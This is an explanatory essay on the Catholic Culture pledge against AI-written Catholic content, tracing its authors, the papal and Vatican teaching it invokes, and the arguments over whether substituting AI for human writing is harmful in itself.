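# The Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text

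## What the pledge is and who is behind it

On 7 October 2026, the American website Catholic Culture published the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text (PAACCT) and invited Catholic institutions, writers, editors, artists and media producers to sign it. Signatories publicly promise to avoid certain uses of artificial intelligence and to be responsible and honest about any other use. Thomas Mirus, who edits the site, wrote the text with Eamonn Clark, a moral theologian on its staff. The pledge addresses a practical question for Catholic media, which is whether to publish the fluent homilies, saints' lives and opinion columns that software can now produce in seconds.

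Before the pledge appeared on 7 October, Mirus invited many people in Catholic media to sign it. Eric Sammons, the editor of the opinion magazine *Crisis*, declined and gave his reasons on 8 October in *Why I Didn’t Sign the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content*. Sammons (2026) supports the spirit of the pledge, and *Crisis* already refuses articles written by machines, but he objects to some of the wording and to public pledges in general. On 14 October Mirus and Clark discussed the text on the site's own podcast, in the episode *Explaining the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text w/ Eamonn Clark*. Sammons treats the pledge as the work of Mirus alone, but Catholic Culture, which is in a better position to know, credits both men as co-authors in the podcast's description.

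This account of the pledge is based on the editor's note at the top of the text, the opening of the preamble, and the two clauses that Sammons quotes. It does not cover the other clauses, the clarifications or the names of the signatories.

### Catholic Culture and the two authors

Catholic Culture is the main work of Trinity Communications, a non-profit corporation in the United States. According to Catholic Culture's *Trinity Communications* page, the corporation's sole purpose is to advance the Catholic faith through the media and education, and it is funded by donations from Catholics around the world. The pledge therefore comes from a private organisation, not a diocese or Vatican office, and does not bind Catholics who have not signed it.

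Jeffrey Mirus, Thomas's father, founded Trinity in 1985 as a mail-order publisher and bookseller. According to Catholic Culture's *History*, the company started publishing periodicals in 1990, over-extended itself, and began exploring online options in 1992. It set up a Catholic bulletin-board service, which let people exchange messages and files by computer before most had the web. In 1995 it merged the service into the Catholic broadcaster EWTN and built EWTN a website. A year later it launched its own site, PetersNet.net, which it renamed CatholicCulture.org in 2003. In 2006 it bought Catholic World News, an early online news service, and kept its founding editor, Philip Lawler. The site now carries news, commentary, a library of Church documents, podcasts and audiobooks.

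The pledge is unlikely to stem from a general dislike of computers, since the people behind it put Catholic publishing online before most publishers had thought of it. It also circulated within a small circle. Lawler once edited *Crisis*, according to Catholic Culture's *Leadership* page, and that magazine's current editor declined to sign.

Thomas Mirus succeeded his father, Jeffrey, as president of Trinity in 2023 and is also editor-in-chief of the website; Jeffrey still chairs the board. Thomas came to the job through podcasting. He started the Catholic Culture Podcast, an interview show, in 2018 and built a small network of programmes around it. Before that he was a musician, which gives him a personal stake in whether art needs a human artist. Catholic Culture's *Thomas V. Mirus, President & Editor-in-Chief* mentions a bachelor's degree in jazz piano and years of professional playing,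 and he wrote and performed the podcast's theme music.

Mirus had argued against AI art well before the pledge. In *Christians against AI art*, a January 2025 podcast episode, Mirus (2025) and guest Susannah Black Roberts, a senior editor of the magazine *Plough*, discussed the new habit among some Christians of using AI to make pictures of the saints. They argued that "AI art" is a contradiction in terms and compared it to pornography, saying that it relieves the urge to create without giving people what they actually want. They also argued that people should not hand over to technology what is special to human beings, above all worship, and warned of demonic influence through AI.

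The editor's note presents the pledge as "following the lead of Pope Leo XIV", though Mirus already held the core of this view under the previous pope, before Leo's election in May 2025. Mirus can sincerely cite Leo's later teaching, but his conviction can hardly have come from it. More likely, the teaching gave him an authoritative text that other Catholics could gather around. The note is also much milder than the 2025 podcast episode. It doesn't mention demons or pornography, and an editor who found the episode overheated could still agree with every line of the note.

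People at the site also differ in emphasis. In July 2026, three months before the pledge, Jeffrey Mirus published an essay there, *Human reality remains*. He calls AI "just another tool" in the subtitle and argues that it can be very useful but cannot stand in for human intelligence, because it has no spiritual mind and so does not really think. Father and son agree on the point that matters for the pledge, that a machine should not take the place of a thinking person, but the father sounds much more relaxed about AI.

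Catholic Culture's *Eamonn Clark, STL* lists Clark as the organisation's Development Director and as a moral theologian who has lived in Italy for ten years. He earned his STL, or licentiate in sacred theology, a Church degree that comes before the doctorate, at the Angelicum, the Dominican-run university in Rome. He is finishing a doctorate there on the social teaching of Pius XI, who was pope between the two world wars. Catholic World Report's *Articles by Eamonn Clark* also lists bioethics and family ethics among his interests.

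The combination may explain some of the wording. One clause that Sammons quotes refers to the "inherent harm" of using AI as a substitute for human thought, and separately to the "potential harms" of using it as a background tool. Moral theologians constantly distinguish between an act that is bad in itself and an act that is bad only if something goes wrong. Clark may have drafted that clause, though this is a guess.

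### What the text contains

Catholic Culture's *Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text (PAACCT)* has four parts, preceded by a short editor's note by Mirus. The preamble opens with a long quotation on how AI systems differ from human intelligence, taken from *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) that Leo XIV issued in May 2026. The pledge itself is written in the first person, with phrases such as "I will verify" and "I have a duty". The third part, headed "conditions and clarifications", answers questions about particular uses of AI and classifies those uses as allowed or prohibited. The last part is the list of signatories.

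The clause about using AI "in a responsible and honest way" settles very little by itself, since nearly everyone who uses AI would claim to do so responsibly. The detailed rulings are in the clarifications, so the editor asks people in a note to read the whole page before they apply.

In the same note, Mirus gives the pledge three aims. The first is for Catholics who write, edit and make things to "stand together" for thought and communication as essential human activities, against what the note describes as an ongoing attempt to replace them. The second is openness, because a public commitment tells the audience something about how the work was made. The third is to set a standard for Catholic "use and non-use" of AI, in keeping with the Church's understanding of the person, society and culture. This last aim extends well beyond the signers, because readers may start to judge publications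 that never joined by the same standard.

Individuals and representatives of institutions can sign by filling in an online form, and Catholic Culture adds new names over time. The site calls this an "application form", which suggests that someone reviews each request before the name goes up, though the editor's note mentions no test for applicants. It is presumably harder for an institution than for a novelist to know what tools were used, because a magazine signs on behalf of its staff and perhaps outside contributors, whose drafts it receives only when they are finished.

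Catholic Culture's own summary describes the signatories as "a number of Catholic institutions, publications, writers, and media producers", and the podcast page describes them as prominent Catholic writers, thinkers and artists. Sammons, who had no reason to flatter the project, writes that he highly respects many of them. These descriptions suggest that the signatories have some standing in Catholic media, but they don't show how long the list is or how many of the people Mirus approached declined to sign.

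Signatories may still use AI for some purposes, although the pledge's name and the banner that Catholic Culture now runs across its pages ("No AI writing!") could suggest a total ban. The note asks them to "eschew certain uses of AI" and to use it responsibly and honestly otherwise, and there is a list of allowed uses. The clauses in Sammons's reply confirm this. One ends with the words "if I choose to use it at all", which leaves the choice with the signatory. The other is a promise to check research data from AI against other sources before making positive use of it in published work. A signatory may therefore ask a chatbot when a council met or which letter of Augustine deals with lying, provided they check the answer as the clause requires.

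The pledge reserves its strongest language for the use of AI in place of human "thought, conversation, creativity, and expression". The banner is accurate if read narrowly, as a statement about who does the writing.

### How the software writes, and two terms

The pledge is aimed at generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of examples. In rough outline, a developer of a text system gathers an enormous quantity of writing and has a program, the language model, repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer that people want. When a user asks for, say, a reflection on the feast of St Francis, the model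 calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the reflection is complete. Many current systems also search the web or work through a problem at length before they answer, but they still compose the words this way.

Most sentences that AI produces are new, but their patterns come from human writers. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on AI and human intelligence, describes how developers can train AI on the results of human creativity, and how it can then produce text or images that people cannot tell from human work, often with a speed and skill that match or exceed those of humans. This skill is awkward for a religious publisher because editors could reject clumsy prose without a pledge, but Mirus and Clark have to object to articles that may be well written.

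Much of the debate depends on the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted work. A piece is *AI-generated* if a machine composed its words or images, even if a person asked for it and approved the result. A piece is *AI-assisted* if a person composed it and used AI for a limited task, such as research, transcription or correction. For example, an article on Advent in a parish newsletter is AI-generated if the editor has a chatbot write it, however carefully the editor reads it before printing, but AI-assisted if the editor writes it and has the chatbot correct the spelling.

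Catholic publications were making this distinction independently of the pledge. *U.S. Catholic* does not publish articles written by AI, and it requires writers to disclose any generative AI they used for research, writing or editing. *Crisis* expects the human author to write the whole article but accepts AI for "cleaning up and tightening" it. Both policies rule out an Advent article written by a chatbot and allow a spelling check. They are less clear about an editor who writes a loose 300-word draft and has AI turn it into a polished 200-word article, since the ideas are the editor's but many of the sentences may not be.

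## What papal teaching says about AI and human expression

The pledge's claim to follow Pope Leo XIV is broadly fair. Leo urged people several times in 2026 not to let machines think and create for them. He also wants people to be honest about AI and to check its answers, both of which the pledge requires. But the pledge is stricter than Leo about AI content and text. He tells media companies to label what AI has made, while signatories promise not to let AI write for them at all.

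### Paragraph 99 of the encyclical

Catholic Culture opens the preamble with a quotation from paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that 1891 letter, Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution and began the modern tradition of Catholic social teaching, so the choice of date puts AI in the same class of problem as industrialization. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) puts the new encyclical's length at 42,000 words in five chapters.

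Leo begins the passage by warning against equating machine "intelligence" with human intelligence. He writes that the systems "merely imitate certain functions" of human intelligence. For instance, a chatbot can write a decent letter of condolence because its developers trained it on many texts in which people console each other.

He then concedes that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing capacity, and that it brings "tangible benefits across many fields". Mirus and Clark deserve credit for not trimming that sentence, because it makes the passage less convenient for anyone who wants to reject the technology outright.

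Leo limits this concession by saying that all this power "remains entirely tied to data processing". He writes that the systems have no body and no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. They also do not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Much of the argument depends on the phrase "from within", because a model trained on thousands of accounts of grief can describe it accurately without ever having lost anyone.

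Leo also says that AI has no conscience. It does not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences, so if a chatbot invents a scandal about a bishop and a magazine prints it, the editor is responsible. Leo concludes from these limits that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". He adds that their "learning" is statistical adaptation, unlike the way a person grows through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity.

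Leo uses "understanding" in a demanding sense that includes the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. Many philosophers would dispute his conclusion that AI lacks understanding. If understanding a text means being able to explain it, correct it and apply it to a new case, a good chatbot already understands quite a lot. In Leo's sense, though, a machine could pass every written test and still not understand, so better models will not refute his argument. The Vatican had already taken this position in a footnote to its January 2025 note *Antiqua et nova*, where it wrote that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature".

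In paragraph 99, Leo describes what machines are, but Mirus and Clark need a further claim to get from that description to a rule for writers and editors. They could argue, for example, that Catholic writing ought to come from somebody who understood it while composing it. An editor who has a chatbot write an Advent article, reads it closely and agrees with every word understands it by the time it goes to print. Paragraph 99 doesn't settle whether that is good enough, which depends partly on whether replacing human thought is harmful in itself.

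The rest of the case has to come from what Leo says about expression and the media. He is not hostile to the technology in general. According to katoliku.ee's summary of the letter, *Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical “Magnifica humanitas”* (2026), he wants technology to develop "without the heart regressing".

### Leo on writing, art and the media

The papal text closest to the pledge is *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), an annual message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. It is dated 24 January 2026, four months before the encyclical. Leo starts from two old words for a person, the Greek *prósōpon*, which meant "face", and the Latin *persona*, which he connects with the sound of a voice. He argues that faces and voices are sacred because God made human beings in his image to be partners in conversation. AI therefore intrudes on "the deepest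 level of communication, that of human relationships", he argues, when it simulates a voice, wisdom or friendship.

He applies this to creative work. He writes that AI has increasingly taken over the production of texts, music and videos, and that much of the human creative industry could be replaced by the label "Powered by AI". The public would become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts and anonymous products without ownership or love". He also objects to companies using the masterpieces of art and literature as "mere training grounds for machines".

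Leo gives two reasons against handing over the work to AI. The first is that people who avoid the effort of thinking and settle for "artificial statistical compilations" risk weakening their own mental, emotional and communication skills "in the long run". This risk comes from habitual use, so a writer who used AI once a year could reasonably claim to avoid it. The second reason concerns the act itself. Renouncing creativity and surrendering imagination to machines, Leo writes, "would mean burying the talents we have been given". He is alluding to the Gospel parable in which a servant does wrong by hiding his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use, even though he returns all of it. On this view, a columnist who hands over the writing has wasted a gift even if the column is excellent.

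The second argument is closer to what Mirus and Clark call inherent harm, but it leaves open how much delegation counts as surrender. A columnist who has software write every column has surrendered something, but it would be odd to say the same of a composer who asks software for an alternative chord and then rejects the suggestion.

The practical part of the message is more moderate. Leo writes that AI can provide "support and assistance" with communication, and that the task is to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. He hopes people can make the tools their "allies", on the basis of responsibility, cooperation and education. Among the duties he gives to different groups, media companies must clearly mark content that AI has generated or manipulated and distinguish it from human work, and users should "always employ external validation of the sources" that AI gives them. The pledge's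 clause about research data, which Sammons quotes, is very close to the duty for users.

The duty to label AI-made content makes the message harder to cite in favour of a ban, because a label is only needed if someone publishes such content. But the duty doesn't show that Leo approves of Catholic publishers doing so. He is addressing the whole media industry, most of which was never going to give up AI, so the rule is naturally a minimum. A magazine that publishes no AI writing also complies with it.

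Leo writes in the message that education should enable "families, communities and associations to develop practical criteria" for a healthier culture of communication. This line supports the pledge more than the message's best-known phrases do, because the pledge is a set of practical criteria from an association. It gives groups like Catholic Culture a reason to write such rules, though other groups may write different ones.

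His later remarks keep the same balance. In May, three days before the encyclical came out, Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, spoke of "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human", which he blamed on the unbridled promotion of technology and chatbots that exploit people's need for relationships. He repeated his January formula that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", and said he hoped the encyclical would help to answer it. But he also wanted young people to learn to integrate technology into a Christian life, and he hoped for "a restored trust in technology", which he described as a product of human genius. This suggests he does not think Catholics should keep away from it.

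### What *Antiqua et nova* adds

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et nova* under Pope Francis, so the main ideas predate Leo's pontificate. *Antiqua et nova* says AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12), and calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). It adds that because AI imitates human work so well, people can no longer assume they know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine (paragraph 59).

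The note's firmest moral language on this subject concerns deception. Paragraph 62 calls passing AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes a grave ethical violation, and using it to deceive in education or human relationships immoral. Paragraph 84, on education and research, sets a "decisive guideline" that the use of AI should always be transparent and never misrepresented. A columnist who signs an AI-written essay as their own would violate the principle behind both paragraphs, even if the essay were orthodox and accurate. This objection would not apply if the byline disclosed that AI wrote the essay.

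Both sides of the debate over AI and creativity can find support in the note. In paragraph 66, the Vatican says that AI could let workers concentrate on more innovative tasks and "open new horizons for creativity". In paragraph 70, it insists that AI should assist human judgment, not replace it, and must never degrade creativity. It repeats the point more generally in paragraph 112, saying that AI should complement human intelligence without replacing "its richness". It addresses writing more directly in paragraph 82, where it complains that many AI systems give students answers instead of prompting them to work things out or "write text for themselves".

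Defenders of AI-made work can point to paragraph 89, where the Vatican asks people who "produce and share AI-generated content" to be diligent in verifying its truth but does not tell them to stop. It also says in paragraph 40 that people can direct AI toward good or bad ends, like any other product of human creativity.

In paragraph 41 of the note, the Vatican adds that the means matter morally as well as the ends, so a good purpose doesn't make every use acceptable. This is important for religious publishing, where the purpose is nearly always good. Someone who generates fifty lives of the saints to bring readers to the faith has an admirable aim, but that aim doesn't settle whether the method is proper. Mirus and Clark need only this principle from the note to begin their argument.

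### The advice on homilies

Leo made his best-known remark on AI writing on 19 February 2026, at a meeting with the priests of Rome. After a public speech, he answered four questions from priests in private, off camera (Mancini, 2026, *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*). During that exchange, he introduced the subject with "incidentally" and invited the priests "to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*).

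He again gave two reasons. The first was that the brain needs exercise, just as muscles die if people do not use them. The second and more important was that to give a true homily is "to share the faith", which AI will never be able to do. He said parishioners want to see the priest's own faith and his experience of having known and loved Christ.

The headlines changed the remark slightly. In both Mancini's headline and Catholic Review's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, the pope tells priests how to "write" homilies. Leo invited priests to resist using AI to prepare homilies, which is softer than telling them not to and covers more than writing. A priest who asks a chatbot where Augustine discusses a Gospel passage, checks the reference and then writes every word himself has arguably used AI to prepare. The pledge allows that kind of research. Leo may have meant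 only the composing, since a literature search doesn't stop a priest from sharing his faith, but his wording leaves some doubt.

The reasons behind the advice on homilies apply to other writing to different degrees. The point about exercising the brain applies to anyone who writes for a living, Catholic or not. The point about sharing the faith applies well to a devotional reflection or a conversion story, where the reader wants to hear from a believer. It applies only partly to a news report, whose readers mainly want to know whether it is true, and poorly to a list of Mass times. The pledge covers many kinds of Catholic content, so the homily remark supports some parts of it much better than others.

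### How much authority the texts have

Catholics owe some papal statements more deference than others. The Second Vatican Council taught in paragraph 25 of *Lumen gentium*, its 1964 constitution on the Church, that the faithful owe a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's official teaching even when he is not speaking infallibly. It said they should judge how firmly he means to teach something by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and his manner of speaking. In 1990 the Vatican's doctrinal office qualified this in *Donum veritatis*, noting that Church authorities' judgments may have shortcomings when they apply principles to changing circumstances.

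An encyclical is a high-ranking form of ordinary papal teaching, though popes very rarely use one to define a dogma. Catholics should therefore take very seriously the distinction Leo draws in paragraph 99 between a person and a machine, since it concerns human nature, on which the Church claims to teach with authority. His remark that AI brings benefits in many fields describes the current state of the technology, and Catholics can revise it as the technology changes.

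*Antiqua et nova* ranks lower because it is not the pope's own letter. The heads of the two departments signed it, and Francis approved it and ordered its publication. Paragraph 49 introduces the practical chapter, which contains nearly all the material on creativity and deception, as "not exhaustive" and as a contribution to dialogue. Despite this modest introduction, the moral principles behind the chapter, such as the duty not to deceive, are much older and bind Catholics anyway.

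Leo's January message is official papal teaching in an annual format that popes use for pastoral guidance, and it carries less weight than an encyclical. The homily remark is the least formal of these statements, but it has special weight for the clergy who heard it because the pope, as bishop of Rome, is their own bishop. For others, such as a lay novelist in Ohio, it is only good advice from a pope.

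The council's test of repetition supports the pledge in one respect. The idea that AI may assist people but should not replace them in thought and judgment appears in *Antiqua et nova* under Francis and again in Leo's message. In September 2025, the Vatican's *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025) similarly mentioned AI "authoring entire texts" and maintained that such tools cannot replace human empathy, ethics and moral responsibility. A rule against publishing anything a machine has composed has no similar record of repetition.

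### Refusal or engagement

Some Catholics take the teaching as grounds for refusing to use AI. EWTN's *Catholics Against AI* introduces a report on a "small but growing movement" against using AI at all, a position that goes well beyond the pledge. The Catholic podcast New Polity went through Leo's January message line by line and presented it as a critical look at a technology that imitates persons. In *AI might be eating what remains of your Catholic soul*, Graham (2026) argues that university administrators who have AI explain what makes their institution Catholic are doing what they deplore in students. He calls this an affront to human dignity. It's a good example because the institution is supposed to be describing its own convictions, and if nobody there can do that without a chatbot, its problem goes beyond the quality of the writing.

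Other Catholics read the same teaching as a call to engage with AI. Catholic World Report's *Catholic tech leaders urge ethical boundaries for AI* (2026) covers technologists who said the faithful must harness AI for human dignity. On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, a public radio programme about the encyclical, featured Father Michael Baggot, who teaches at two pontifical universities in Rome. Baggot also sits on the scholarly advisory board of Magisterium AI, a chatbot built to generate Catholic text. He evidently sees no contradiction between advising it and explaining the pope's teaching to the public.

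Archbishop Josafá Menezes da Silva requires any use of AI in his archdiocese's communications to respect the truth about a person's appearance, voice and statements (Catholic World Report, *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications*, 2026). He evidently expects his communications staff to use AI.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that some traditionalist Catholics and others on the religious right were upset that Leo had not banned AI. The speaker said they had wanted him to call for a "Butlerian jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

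The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The pledge permits research with AI, so signatories can engage with the tool without letting it write for them. The disagreement is only over a person who has AI compose a piece, understands and checks the result, and labels it honestly.

Neither *Antiqua et nova* nor Leo's text recommends machine-made stories or paintings, so the engagement reading has less support on this point than its defenders may suppose. The phrase "new horizons for creativity" in *Antiqua et nova* comes from a paragraph about jobs, where the hope is that software will take over routine work and leave people freer to create. That supports using AI to transcribe an interview, for example, so that the journalist has time to write the article. Leo's "allies" are likewise tools that help people communicate.

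Still, the case for refusing AI does not amount to a prohibition. "Surrendering" one's imagination is a strong description that doesn't obviously fit a parish secretary who puts one labeled, AI-generated drawing of a Christmas tree on a flyer. In paragraph 110 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican asks users, families, institutions and governments, each at their proper level, to evaluate individual applications of AI in their particular contexts. Mirus and Clark can fairly say they are doing this, and so can an editor who weighs the same teaching and adopts a different house rule, or who, like Sammons, agrees with much of the pledge but doesn't sign it.

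### Duties, advice and open questions

Papal teaching treats some rules about AI as close to obligations. Catholics may not use AI to deceive, so they may not present an AI-written essay as a person's own work. People who share AI-generated material must take care that it is true, and a human being remains responsible for it. Leo also says media companies have a duty to label such material, though he leaves the form and size of the label to them.

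Other parts of papal teaching on AI are advice, some of it strongly worded. Priests should resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. Everyone should keep using their own mind and imagination, and be wary of a culture that replaces artists with software. A Catholic writer could ignore this advice without breaking a rule, but would need a better reason than convenience.

Neither Leo's January message nor *Antiqua et nova* settles how much a chatbot may rework a paragraph before the writing stops being the author's, or whether a machine may translate an article. Catholic media bodies have begun to write guidelines on such cases. If a Catholic publisher brought out an AI-written life of St Francis, with every fact checked and a clear notice on the cover, Leo would probably still ask why nobody had wanted to write it. The book would break the pledge, but not any rule in the January message,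 *Antiqua et nova* or the advice on homilies.

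## Is replacing human thought with AI harmful in itself?

The pledge rules out even an accurate, clearly labelled AI-written life of St Francis. Mirus and Clark's reason is the "inherent harm" of using AI "to substitute for human thought, conversation, creativity, and expression". A good argument supports this claim for homilies and other personal testimony. But the claim covers far more than that, and some of what it covers seems to harm nobody, so "inherent" is too strong.

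### What the clause claims

The clause separates the inherent harm of replacing human thought with AI from the "potential harms" of using AI as a background tool. A potential harm depends on something going wrong. A writer who asks a chatbot for the date of a council may get the wrong date, or may become worse at research over the years, but if neither happens there is no harm. An inherent harm belongs to the act itself, so it would remain even if the facts were right, the reader learned something, nobody was misled and the writer got no lazier.

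Catholic moral theology has a much stronger term, "intrinsically evil", for acts that nobody may do for any reason. Clark, as a moral theologian, must know the term, but the clause doesn't use it. An inherent harm can still be worth accepting. For example, a patient always loses a limb in an amputation, but surgeons rightly perform amputations to save lives. So a signatory could believe that substitution always does some harm without believing that it is always wrong. Many people could also accept the duty at the end of the clause, to use AI responsibly and honestly, while doubting the reason given for it.

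Sammons is roughly in this position. He calls the pledge's language "too broad and sweeping", and after quoting this clause he writes that he is not sure how much he agrees with it. He doesn't reject the whole idea, because he thinks people should never offload opinion pieces to machines, however good the machines are. But he also supports many uses of AI, and the clause covers thought and conversation of every kind, religious or not. A parish treasurer who has a chatbot draft a reminder about unpaid hall fees has used AI in place of human expression, and it is hard to believe that this is harmful in itself.

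One problem is that the word "substitute" is ambiguous. If it means replacing thinking that a person should have done, the harm follows almost by definition, but the clause doesn't help anyone decide which thinking that is. If it means having AI do any mental task a person could have done, the clause covers the hall fees and much else.

### The argument in four steps

The clause asserts the harm but contains no argument for it. The argument below is reconstructed from Catholic writers who were making their own points about AI, and Mirus and Clark might put it differently.

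1. Religious communication is one person addressing another.
2. To address someone in this way, a speaker has to understand the message and take responsibility for it.
3. AI does not understand and cannot take responsibility.
4. So AI-generated work presented as religious communication is defective, even when it is accurate.

This conclusion is narrower than the clause because it applies only to religious communication that someone presents as such. A defect is also not quite a harm, though people who wanted genuine religious communication and got a defective version have lost something.

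### Is religious communication always personal?

Louis Cameli, an 81-year-old priest of the Archdiocese of Chicago, argues for the personal view in *Priests: Please, don’t let A.I. write your homilies for you* (2026). He had asked ChatGPT what Louis Cameli has to say about synodality, the current Catholic term for a more consultative Church. In about a minute, ChatGPT produced a three-page report without errors, and he thought it summarised his work better than he could have. So his objection to AI homilies doesn't depend on AI getting things wrong.

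Cameli objects to the absence of a believer. In his view, preaching passes on a person, Jesus Christ, from one believer to another. He cites a motto that the Dominicans took from Thomas Aquinas, about handing on to others what one has contemplated. Doing this takes self-disclosure and vulnerability, so he calls preaching an act of intimacy, though a public one. He applies the point to parents, teachers and catechists as well as priests. He also thinks that congregations can sense whether the priest believes what he is saying. His evidence for that is thin. A friend of his suspected that a homily was AI-generated, but Cameli is not sure why, and he doesn't report that anyone asked the priest.

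Morin, a priest and seminary professor from Nebraska, reaches a similar view through a thought experiment in *A Disembodied Gospel*. He imagines a chatbot confessor that never tires, knows canon law, suits its advice to each penitent and has the approval of the Vatican's doctrinal office. He writes that every instructed Catholic knows it could not replace a priest's absolution, and argues that this is because the Church is a network of people bound together by love. In his view, Christ showed that love by offering his own body, so ministers have to pass it on in person. Morin applies the same reasoning to homilies. He argues that a priest with an AI homily is "delivering something he does not possess", while a caring but untalented priest can preach badly and still "radiate love".

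Morin's thought experiment about a chatbot in the confessional is weak evidence about whether a chatbot should write a reflection for a magazine. A kind and learned laywoman can't absolve anyone either, because in Catholic belief absolution requires a priest, and nobody concludes that she shouldn't write about the faith. His emphasis on the body is also a problem, since written work never involves bodily presence. St Paul's letters taught people who were hundreds of miles away from him. Morin partly answers this by saying that reading can bring about "a kind of remote communion" with an author. That would distinguish Paul's letters from a chatbot's text, which has no author for readers to be in communion with.

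A simpler objection, which also limits Leo's advice on homilies, is that much religious writing, such as a glossary of liturgical terms, only passes on information. Cameli agrees that passing on information has its place. Catholics also pray every Sunday in words whose authors hardly anyone could name. This objection excludes reference material and routine notices from the argument, but doesn't change how the argument applies to homilies.

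Morin would resist even that, because he wants to keep AI out of every activity of the Church, including the parish bulletin. He concedes that there may be "no immediate or obvious harm" in an AI-produced bulletin, but he fears that the habit would slowly change how people see their parish, until they treated a community of love as something to run efficiently. He may be right, but this harm is only potential, because it depends on attitudes changing over time. So even the strictest of these writers doesn't identify an inherent harm in the bulletin.

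### Who understands the text and answers for it

Chad Engelland, a philosopher at the University of Dallas, argues in the Jesuit magazine *America* that speech needs a responsible speaker (Engelland, 2025). He observes that people often repeat what "one says" without considering it, for example that poetry is useless. But someone who says "I think that poetry is useless" stakes their own credibility on the claim and implies that they took reasonable care to find out whether it is true. He takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Sokolowski, who calls such a speaker an "agent of truth". Engelland argues that when a chatbot writes "I", no responsible person is behind the word.

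Engelland worries that people will use AI to avoid the effort of moving from what they say to what they think. He advises readers not to let algorithms write even their pleasantries. Other Catholic writers go further and treat writing as part of thinking. Hurley, discussing the encyclical on a podcast, cites John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal and saint, who described writing as "thinking out into language". In Newman's view, writers don't finish their thoughts before looking for words. Jeffrey Bishop and Charles Freiberg make a similar point about students in *From Essay to Disputation* (Church Life Journal, 2025), arguing that writing essays builds the habit of rational thinking.

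If Newman is right, a columnist who has AI write the column and then approves it has skipped some of the thinking. That is a real loss in many cases, though perhaps not in all. A speaker who has given the same talk on Lent for thirty years may learn nothing by typing it out again, and some people do their thinking aloud. A writer in The Catholic Herald (2026) warns that "We are outsourcing thought itself", but also describes using ChatGPT to turn "rambling voice notes into coherent prose", and presumably did some of the thinking while recording the notes.

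The theologian Paul J. Griffiths attacks the link between writing and thought more directly in *Ghosts and Dolls*, an essay in *The Lamp*, which also published Morin. He compares dismissing a text because AI wrote it with dismissing a novel because a woman wrote it, the prejudice that led the Brontë sisters and George Eliot to publish under men's names. He answers the obvious objection that women think and machines don't by arguing that people mostly speak and write fluently, without deliberating. His examples include greetings, technical prose and much extempore preaching. Deliberate thought tends to begin when fluency fails, as when an English speaker writing in French can't decide between *espoir* and *espérance* for "hope". On this view, if the absence of thought taints machine writing, it also taints most human writing, especially the fluent passages. Griffiths concludes that people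 can judge AI writing only by reading it.

Griffiths defeats the claim that AI text is defective simply as text. Cameli and Morin can mostly avoid this problem because they care about who is speaking to whom. A husband who texts "love you" from the train may not be thinking at all, but his wife would mind if she learned that an app had been sending the messages, even though she could not have discovered this by reading them more closely. Griffiths does not refute the claim that something can be wrong with using AI text to address a person. The argument for inherent harm is therefore stronger when it relies on the relationship between the two people than when it relies on a thought behind each sentence.

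The Lamp's *About This Issue 34* gives another reason to care about the source. It discusses the Donatists, early Christians who held that wicked priests could not baptize. On its account, they were wrong about sacraments, but the Gospel passage behind their view was about teachers, and a bad teacher does bear bad fruit, so it is fair to ask what kind of teacher a chatbot such as Claude is. But in that passage Christ tells his followers to recognise false prophets by their fruits, which is fairly close to Griffiths's advice to read the text and see.

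The point about responsibility is easier to answer, because a person can take responsibility for words that a machine composed. An editor who checks an AI-written article and publishes it in the magazine's name is responsible for every sentence. The Catholic Media Association's guidelines, as Catholic Review reports, place responsibility for AI at every stage "solely with humans". Bishops already sign letters that their staff drafted. Engelland's own standard also allows for this. If a sincere assertion means staking one's credibility after taking reasonable care about the truth, an editor can do that for a text the editor didn't write. The objection therefore shows that AI text does not inherently lack a responsible person, and that it lacks one only when the people who publish it are careless.

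### Will AI always lack understanding?

The claim that AI doesn't understand what it produces comes mainly from Leo's encyclical, where understanding includes love, experience and relationships. Engelland (2026), in *The Pope urges us to choose a human future*, compares AI to a portrait, which looks like a person but isn't one. He also argued in his earlier article that chatbots only echo what people typically say. That description is out of date, because developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check. A model trained this way may still not care about truth, but its output is no longer just an average of what people have written.

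Catholic Insight (2026) stages a debate in which an enthusiast lists things people once thought computers couldn't do, from chess to songwriting, and warns against betting on "the side that just keeps retreating". This is a good warning about predicting what AI will be able to do, but it has less force against Leo's claim, which doesn't depend on how well AI performs.

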